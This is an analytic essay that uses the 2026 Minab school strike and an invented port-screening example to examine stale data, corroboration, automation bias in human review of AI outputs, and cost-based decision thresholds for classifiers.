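On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A later Bloomberg investigation found that at least 123 children died. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible.

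The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to the newspaper's analysis of satellite images, a fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The images also show that nearby watchtowers disappeared and the building gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. A play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

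The American record of the site was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as a military target when it passed its data to Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war. Centcom officers used that data to create the strike coordinates.

One analyst had noticed the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a June report in the Los Angeles Times. The analyst recorded it in a digital tool not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

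The Decoder also reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, pictures from 2019 should already have shown the playground, so their age doesn't fully explain the error. Someone also needed to check them to see whether the building was still military.

The Pentagon's software for developing targets warned officers to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. US procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether Centcom used it.

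Public sources could also have revealed the mistake. The school had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

A similar error occurred in 1999, long before the military had such software. Using outdated maps, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

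### What part did Maven play?

The US military used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. The data company Palantir builds it, and it grew out of the Project Maven image recognition discussed earlier. The system puts many kinds of intelligence on one map, suggests which weapons to use against a target, and lets officers order the strike from the same screen. Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that people remain responsible for checking the labels the system's AI models put on images.

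Accounts conflict on AI's role in the Minab strike. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven at the time. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In May, Klare (2026) wrote in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he also called AI's role in the strike unclear.

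Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives a different history. His sources, including former military officials, told the news site Semafor that the base was probably on a target list the US had compiled over decades. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Officials similarly told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

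Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Software that compares old and new satellite images existed, but by his own account, reviewers normally requested that comparison only after noticing something odd, and with outdated information they had little reason to suspect anything. The software might well have spotted the school if someone had run it on that site.

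In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased internal review, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the findings, which attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan writes a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, and his headline overstates AI's role, since the findings he describes include other causes.

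The staffing cuts removed people whose job was to look for civilians. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) also reports that Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon program, ended in 2025, that had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. An up-to-date map like that might have shown the school even though the target database did not.

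Some Centcom staff reportedly thought that Maven would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Palantir's defense and the review's reported findings can both be true. None of these accounts describes Maven turning a correct record into a wrong one. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed. But a system can work as programmed and still contribute to a disaster if its users believe it runs a check that it doesn't. The planners in 1999 made a similar assumption about the CIA. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) holds the Pentagon responsible and compares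 Minab with earlier US strikes, including one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan.

Software can make bad records more dangerous by letting people act on more of them. If 1% of the records on a list of 1,000 targets were wrong and every target was struck, ten strikes would hit the wrong thing, even if every later step went perfectly.

### What has changed since

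Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's full report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not released it by September 20, 2026, according to Erfan. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an officer from outside Centcom submitted findings in April and that Centcom held on to them. Cohen's sources said that Centcom let only a few officers see the interviews with those involved, although the material could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets.

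By early July, the DIA had also not begun the in-depth review of intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years.

Public reports describe only a few changes. According to Erfan, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This could help if one record contradicts another, as the analyst's note from 2019 contradicted the target database, but it can't reveal a change that isn't recorded in any connected source.

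The Pentagon was also moving to restore up to half of the roles that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. None of these reports mentions a new rule requiring someone to verify old target data before a strike.

### When a second check helps

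The usual protection against a bad input is corroboration, which means finding a second source that supports the first. At the port, a container that the classifier has flagged has a 15.4% chance of being dangerous. Suppose inspectors X-ray all 585 flagged containers, and the X-ray is exactly as good as the classifier. It looks suspicious for 90% of dangerous containers and 5% of harmless ones, whatever the classifier made of them:

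| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| Flagged, and X-ray suspicious | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Flagged, but X-ray clear | 9 | about 470 | 1.9% |

Calculating with odds gives the same result. The classifier's flag raised the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, and a suspicious X-ray multiplies them by 18 again, to 324:99, which is a probability of 77%. A clear X-ray lowers the probability to 1.9%, still almost twice the base rate. If the port opened only containers that failed both checks, it would open about 106 instead of 585 but catch 81 dangerous ones instead of 90.

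The rise to 77% depends on the two checks making mistakes independently. Suppose the port replaces the X-ray with a second model that reads the same booking and reacts to the same words. It flags the same 90 dangerous containers and the same 495 harmless ones, so the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 15.4%.

Most pairs of models fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second model agrees with the first on 86 of the 90 dangerous containers and 300 of the 495 harmless ones. Its agreement raises the probability of danger only to 22%. The port can measure how much the two models' errors overlap by running the second model on 100 of the classifier's past false alarms. This model would flag about 60 of them, while an independent check of the same quality would flag about five.

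Even a much better model can't correct a record it has no way to check. Suppose that 4% of the entries in the port's shipper file go out of date each year because a company changes its owner or its products. After seven years, the chance that an entry is wrong is 1 − 0.96^7, or about 25%. That chance stays the same even if ten models read the entry and agree about what it implies. A phone call to the shipper could do more to establish whether the entry is right, though a dishonest shipper might lie.

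### Tracing two sources to one origin

Whether two sources are independent depends on their provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and what people or software did to it. Suppose a port's database, a freight agent's file and an insurer's report all describe a shipper as a furniture maker. The port took the description from a trade register, the agent copied it from the port, and the insurer bought its data from a company that had copied the same register. All three documents repeat one observation, which a clerk at the register made seven years ago.

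The way to check this is to trace each source's information back to a person or instrument that observed the thing directly. If two sources trace back to the same observation, they count as one. If a source's information can't be traced that far, it is safer to assume that the source adds nothing.

When nobody can answer those questions, the contents may offer clues. Two files that share a misspelled name or an unusual rounding probably come from the same source, because independent observers rarely make the same odd mistake. It also helps to ask whether the second source would be wrong if the first were. A risk report written from a false booking would repeat the error, while an X-ray would still show the batteries.

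Observers can also influence each other. An X-ray operator who knows that the classifier flagged a container may look harder for something suspicious, and so be more likely to find it. The port can avoid this by mixing in some unflagged containers and not telling the operator which ones were flagged.

A model's earlier output is sometimes fed back to it as if it were new evidence. If a port's software writes "high risk" into a shipper's history whenever it flags a booking, the shipper's next booking will score higher because of that entry, even if nobody opened the first container. After a few flagged bookings, the history looks like a long record of suspicion, though one model produced all of it. The software should store its flags separately from what inspectors found.

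Platforms that combine many feeds make it harder to see where information came from. A label on a Maven map might rest on several recent observations or on one old database entry, and an analyst can't tell which from the number of sources connected to the system. A language model's summary can add to the problem by repeating a claim from three reports without mentioning that two of them copied it from the third. An analyst should be able to open the original document behind each claim and see its date.

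### Checking the inputs to one decision

An analyst can trace the few inputs that matter most to an important decision, even though nobody can trace every input for 10,000 containers. The analyst can find those few by changing each input in turn and rerunning the model. For the battery trader, removing the credit for past inspections raises the score from 0.12 to 0.73, so the inspection record is the first one to check.

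For each of these inputs, the analyst needs the date of the observation, the name of whoever last verified it, and an idea of what could have changed since. For the battery trader's booking, the answers might look like this:

| Input | Observed | Last verified by | What could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared goods | Nine days ago | Nobody; the shipper wrote it | The shipper may have swapped the goods |
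| Weight | Today | The port's scale | Very little |
| Ten clean inspections | Two to seven years ago | Port inspectors | The owner and the products |

The third column should name someone who checked whether the record matches current real-world conditions. A reviewer who only confirmed that the record was in the file has not checked whether it is correct, and the repeated reviews of the Minab site may have been of this kind. "The system checks that" is an acceptable answer only if the vendor agrees that it does and someone has tested it by entering a record known to be out of date.

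How recent the information needs to be depends on how quickly its subject changes. A bridge is probably where it was ten years ago, but a truck may have moved within the last hour. A building's use can also change, so an old photograph can give the right coordinates for a building that is no longer a target.

The remaining step is to find a source that doesn't depend on the model or the data behind it. For the container, this could be an X-ray or a look inside. For a building, it could be a new satellite image, examined by someone who hasn't seen the existing label, or a search of public maps and websites. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have proposed automating part of this check by comparing military databases with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

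A website that lists a building as a school is a strong reason to look again before firing a missile, but it isn't proof, because public sources can be outdated too and an opponent can fake them. If the analyst can find no independent source, the report should give the age of the evidence along with the label, for example: "The database lists this building as military. The latest image anyone has checked is seven years old."

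## How much time is there, and will a human reviewer catch the errors?

Many organizations respond to worries about a classifier's errors by pointing out that a person reviews its output. How many errors that person catches depends on how long they have for each case and whether they can form their own view before the output influences them.

### Two and a half minutes per container

Suppose the port has to settle all 585 flags in one day, before a ship sails, and has three inspectors who work eight hours each. Together they have 1,440 minutes, or about two and a half minutes per container if nobody takes a break. The table shows how many containers they could cover if they spent the whole day on one kind of check. Both the port and the times are invented.

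| Check | Minutes per container | Containers covered in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the booking | 2 | All 585 |
| Study an existing X-ray | 5 | 288 |
| Call the shipper and confirm the goods | 15 | 96 |
| Open the container | 120 | 12 |

The inspector has time for only the first check, which gives them no information that the classifier didn't already have. The checks that add new information take too long to do for every flag.

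Reviewing flags also can't correct every kind of error, because the inspectors never see the ten dangerous containers that the classifier passed. They can clear some of the 495 false alarms, but any dangerous container they clear by mistake joins those ten. If they clear 300 flags and are right about 280 of them, they are right 93% of the time, but the number of dangerous containers on the ship rises from 10 to 30. Reviewing the 9,415 unflagged containers at the same pace would take about 390 more hours.

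Can the deadline be moved? If the port can hold flagged containers back for a day, the inspectors have twice as long for each. The ship may have to sail on time, but the building in Minab would still have been there a day later. Even when a delay is possible, whether it is worthwhile depends on what the extra time could reveal.

Reported rates of target review in war raise the same problem. The US military's Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models to it, and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026), which relays an account by the journalist Katrina Manson. If 20 people split those targets and spent eight hours a day reviewing them, they would have almost ten minutes per target at the lower rate and less than two at the higher one. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was skeptical of the software at first but ended up repeatedly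 clicking "accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target.

These rates describe what the software could process, not how long anyone spent on a target. Early reports said that officers had only seconds to review each targeting recommendation from Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says those reports are probably wrong, and attributes the way Israel used the system to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. An analyst can avoid relying on such accounts by asking for the review log, which should show the median time per case and how often reviewers accepted the suggestion, on both busy and quiet days.

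### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. A person can act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). A port inspector makes an error of omission if they smell chemicals near a container but walk on because the system didn't flag it.

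An improved classifier may make fewer errors, but a reviewer may be more likely to miss each one, because someone who has seen 99 correct suggestions has little reason to check the hundredth. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people missed errors more often with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

The clearest measurement comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. They saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose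 the correct rating:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Because the researchers invented the AI product and chose its error rate, the experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion affects radiologists, but not how often they would see one at work.

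A 2025 experiment with brain scans found a similar effect in beginners but none in experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 scans, once with an AI tool's markings and once without. On scans where the tool raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the markings and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the experiment is weak evidence that experts are unaffected.

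AI can also make reviewers more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked radiologists in training why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI tool's output. When they had changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A reviewer's confidence may therefore not be independent evidence that the model's output is correct.

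### Spotting enemy aircraft

Experiments on national security decisions have mostly used members of the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds per picture to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

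People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most easily swayed, with a 25% chance of changing their answer after its advice. The chance was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. If knowledge itself causes this pattern, a short introduction to AI could make staff more suggestible before further training makes them less so. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly also changed their answers less often, about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for people who had got them all wrong. These figures include people who rightly accepted good advice, so they are not error rates.

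Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On pictures clear enough for people to check the advice themselves, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following wrong advice from the AI, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested.

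This is encouraging for training but doesn't prove that training works. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They also learn about AI and military technology at West Point, so the study can't show which lessons helped, if any did. No lives depended on the answers. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure seems to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the advice.

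Advice from several models can be harder to resist than advice from one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five models. Each model was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with a small panel than with a single model, but larger panels brought no further improvement. When the models largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. So software that shows an inspector only the majority's label hides a useful warning when one model dissents.

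### What time pressure does

People under time pressure have less opportunity to reconsider the first answer they see. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI advice they received gave the best answer only about 60% of the time. In the second experiment, of 316 participants, some people saw the advice at once and others had to commit to an answer first. Half of the participants worked with timers on the screen.

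The researchers measured overreliance, which they defined as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best answers that people ended up giving themselves:

| | Overreliance | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| No timer, own answer first | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Timer, advice first | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Timer, own answer first | 44% | 55 | 76% |

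Time pressure made people who saw the advice first much more likely to copy its errors. Answering before seeing the advice reduced that risk, but it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and did not significantly improve accuracy, possibly because people who have already committed to an answer also resist good advice. It may still be worthwhile for a reviewer whose main job is to catch the model's errors.

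The advice helped most when people were in a hurry. With a timer and no AI, they scored only 51%, so even flawed advice helped them a great deal. In the first experiment, where the same people worked with and without timers, those who had faced a timer kept working quickly after it was removed. Reviewers rushed during a crisis might also keep rushing afterwards, although an experiment lasting less than an hour is weak evidence for that.

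Emergency doctors, who are trained to make quick decisions, behaved differently. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. While a recording described each case, the clinicians had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when they had both an AI summary of the patient's condition and a recommendation as when they had no AI support. They took no longer to decide, and they benefited even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions.

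Timing may explain why the wrong recommendations did so little harm. The recommendation appeared only when the recording ended, and in about a third of decisions the clinicians had already answered and moved on. Of the 71 times they stayed long enough to see a wrong recommendation, they switched to a wrong answer only twice. Most had already made up their minds, so the recommendation worked as a second opinion. But advice that arrives after the decision can't help, so a port that wants its inspectors to consult an X-ray result has to deliver it before they clear the container.

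### Do high stakes or explanations help?

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found signs that people check less carefully when more depends on the answer, although Johnson had predicted the opposite. Fifty-two online workers diagnosed a bone disease in cartoon creatures. Some were told that the disease was mild and that they could earn a small bonus. Others were told that it was deadly and that they could lose a larger bonus.

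The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it made significantly more errors on cases where the AI was wrong. When their own first diagnosis was right and the AI was wrong, the typical participant in the high-stakes group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The experiment had few participants and stakes of a few pounds, so it can't establish that people defer more in a real emergency, but it is a reason not to assume that a serious decision will make reviewers judge independently.

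Showing reviewers the model's reasons, another common remedy, may not help them spot bad ones, because a language model can write a fluent reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such fluency increases automation bias, though none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) come close to such a test in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a worker earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

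No type of explanation made people more accurate. People followed the prediction significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but the increase with persuasive explanations was not statistically significant. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. That result needs confirmation, but it would explain why people followed a fairly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate themselves. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, which matters to an inspector with two and a half minutes.

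Reviews of many experiments have found mixed results on whether explanations help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference. Their automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and links explanations to larger improvements over people working alone. That link comes from comparing different experiments, so another difference between them may be responsible.

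At the port, an explanation is most useful if the inspector can quickly check it against something other than the model. If the explanation is "The booking declares four tons of furniture, but the scale shows eleven," the inspector can check the scale's record in a few seconds. "This booking matches a high-risk pattern" gives the inspector nothing to check.

### When overriding the model adds errors

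Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Horowitz and Kahn describe too much trust in two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003. The missile batteries had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and established practice favored the automated settings.

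Vaccaro and colleagues measured both sides of this problem. Their reviews express differences in standard deviations, where 0.5 is a moderate difference and a negative number means that the combination did worse:

| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The person or the AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

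People usually performed better with AI advice than without it, but usually worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second row of the update is less certain than the first, because only 171 of its 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for studies and extracted the data for the update, with only small checks by the researchers. Still, the two reviews reach the same conclusion from almost entirely different experiments.

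The 2024 review found that the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One team's experiments show both outcomes. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's answer.

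For a yes-or-no label, the effect of overriding is easy to calculate. When a person and a model disagree about whether a review is fake, exactly one of them is right. Each correct override therefore removes an error, and each mistaken one adds an error:

change in correct answers = correct overrides − mistaken overrides

Suppose people overrode the model on 20 of every 100 hotel reviews. To lower the number of correct answers from 73 to 69, they must have been right in eight of those overrides and wrong in 12. Overriding raises accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the overrides. That standard would still be too low for clearing flags at the port, because a container fire costs far more than an unnecessary inspection.

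A model can be much more accurate than a person doing the same task. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

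At those success rates, if a physician and the system worked through the same 100 hard cases, the physician would get 36 right and the system 83. The physician alone could be right in at most 17 cases, the ones the system got wrong. In that case, both would be right in 19 and the system alone in 64. So when only one of them was right, it would be the system at least 79% of the time. A physician who overrode the system on a general feeling of doubt would probably make the results worse.

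That calculation may not hold in a hospital. Sizov, writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), points out that specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases, and that the comparison included neither. The simulation also did not establish whether patients would do better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The physicians worked separately from the system, so their scores don't show how they would have used its advice. A physician at the bedside may also know something that isn't in the record.

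The best reason to override a model that usually outperforms its reviewer is that the reviewer has information the model didn't have. An inspector who learns that a battery trader has bought a furniture company has good grounds to overrule a low score. But if an inspector clears a high score because the booking "looks fine", they have only reread information the classifier already used. Asking reviewers to write down what information they have that the model lacked would help distinguish these cases.

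### What to arrange beforehand

The most direct protection against automation bias is to have inspectors record their own judgment before they see the score. If this adds 14 seconds per container, as it did per puzzle, it will take about 2.3 of the port's 24 inspector-hours. The port could save time by requiring it only for difficult cases. In an exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70% among people who tended to copy the AI.

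As with the X-ray checks, the queue should include some unflagged containers, so that inspectors can't assume every container in it was flagged. Once the port has opened enough of the containers on which the inspector's recorded judgment and the classifier disagreed, it can count how often each was right and use those results to decide when inspectors should be free to overrule the score.

Sending reviewers fewer flags gives them more time for each. If the port raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, it would flag 185 containers instead of 585, and the inspectors would have almost eight minutes for each. But those 185 include only 66 of the 90 dangerous containers flagged at the old threshold, so the other 24 would pass without review. Suppose inspectors recognize 60% of the dangerous containers in their queue when they hurry and 90% when they don't. They would then catch 54 at the old threshold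 and 59 at the new one. If they recognized 70% when hurrying, they would catch 63 at the old threshold, which would make it the better choice. The port therefore has to measure what share of dangerous containers its inspectors miss when they hurry.

The port can measure how often inspectors miss dangerous bookings by adding invented bookings with known answers to the queue. Inspectors know that the queue contains test bookings but not which ones they are. Ten dangerous test bookings a day would take about 25 minutes to review. If inspectors caught all 60 over six days, a miss rate above 5% would be implausible, at least for dangers like those in the test. Some test bookings should come with a misleadingly low score. If inspectors catch 90% of the dangerous bookings with accurate scores but only 50% of those with misleading ones, they are following the score too closely.

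The test bookings should be as hard to recognize as real ones, and staff have to remove them before they reach the loading list. Supervisors should look at results from busy days separately, because an average over a quiet month could hide what happens when the queue is long.

Finally, someone has to decide what to do with the cases still unreviewed when time runs out. Suppose 100 flagged containers are still waiting when the ship is due to sail. If inspectors worked in random order, about 15 of the 100 are dangerous. If they started with the highest scores, the remaining containers all come from the lowest-scoring band, and only about six are dangerous. Loading them all would then put about six dangerous containers on the ship, while holding them all would delay about 94 harmless ones.

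The right default depends on which error people can still correct later. A held container can go on the next ship, so the port has good reason to hold by default. A planner considering a fixed building on a target list can usually wait until someone has checked it. An air-defense crew can't assume that doing nothing is safe when a missile is approaching, and has to settle its default long before that happens. If no one states a default, the software's settings may determine what happens, for example by releasing every container that no one has marked "hold".

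## At what probability should one act, and when is it worth waiting?

A flagged container at the invented port has a 15.4% chance of being dangerous. Whether that justifies opening it depends on how bad it would be to open a safe container compared with leaving a dangerous one closed. A short calculation turns that comparison into a threshold probability for opening a container.

### The break-even probability

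Let p be the calibrated probability that a container is dangerous, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Opening the container is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of opening, meaning the average over many such containers, is (1 − p) × C_FA. Loading it unopened is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost of loading is p × C_M. Opening is cheaper when

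(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle that a classifier should choose the label with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose a false alarm costs the port 1 unit and a miss costs 50. The port should then inspect a container if the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2%. Each figure is how much more the mistake costs than the right decision would have. If every inspection costs 1 unit and loading a dangerous container costs 51 on average, a miss costs 50 more than an inspection would have. The 51 is an average over many uneventful voyages and a few disastrous fires.

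| Container | Chance it is dangerous | Expected cost of opening | Expected cost of loading | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, base rate 1% | 15.4% | 0.85 | 7.69 | Open |
| Not flagged, base rate 1% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.05 | Load |
| Flagged, base rate 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.98 | 0.88 | Load |

A flag from the same classifier justifies an inspection at a port where 1% of containers are dangerous, but not at one where 0.1% are. At the second port, raising the loss assigned to a miss from 50 to 56 would be enough to reverse the decision.

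The threshold should also change when the consequences of a mistake change. Suffolk Police in England use cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, and normally set the face-match threshold at 0.55 or higher. According to PoliticsHome, the force's policy allows a lower setting in some cases, for example to find suspects immediately after a terrorist attack, when a missed match could lead to deaths.

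### When the score is not a probability

The rule works only with a calibrated probability, and the port's raw scores are far too high. Suppose 3,000 containers that the port doesn't currently flag score above 0.02. If the port applied the 2% threshold directly to its scores, it would open all of them, adding at least 2,990 false alarms and preventing at most ten misses, which would cost a total of 500.

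The port can avoid this by working out what each cutoff would have cost on past containers with known contents:

| Open containers that score above | Opened | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 24 | 64 | 3,224 |
| 0.7 | 185 | 119 | 34 | 1,819 |
| 0.5 | 585 | 495 | 10 | 995 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |

The existing cutoff of 0.5 has the lowest cost of the four, but only because the scores are inflated. If the port corrected its scores and kept the cutoff at 0.5, it would open only the 60 containers in the top row, whose corrected score is 60%. Although the probabilities would be more accurate, the cost would more than triple, from 995 to 3,224.

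Underestimating risk leads to too little action. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical cancer model whose probabilities have been divided by ten. The model still ranks patients just as well, but a man with a 40% risk is told his risk is 4% and turns down a biopsy he needs.

Overconfidence can have the same effect, because it pushes probabilities below 50% down as well as those above 50% up. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through a medical case in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for treating a patient as positive is one third. One group of patients has a true risk of 40%, and treating them as positive cuts the expected loss by 17%. An overconfident model estimates their risk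 at 23%, so they fall below the threshold and the entire reduction is lost.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes two remedies. The user can recalibrate the scores and then apply the formula, or keep the scores and tune the cutoff, as in the port's table.

### Someone else's costs

Many classifiers come with a preset threshold. In scikit-learn, a free and widely used machine learning library, the default is 0.5, which is the break-even probability only if both mistakes are equally bad. The library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this is probably not the best choice. In its example, accepting a bad borrower costs about five times as much as turning away a good one, so a lender with calibrated scores should refuse anyone whose risk of being a bad borrower is above about one in six, or 17%.

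Choosing a model by its accuracy also treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, used a language model to search 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences for the measures researchers applied to yes-or-no classifiers. At two of the conferences, accuracy had a share of more than 50%. The most accurate model may be the wrong one for a port where a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

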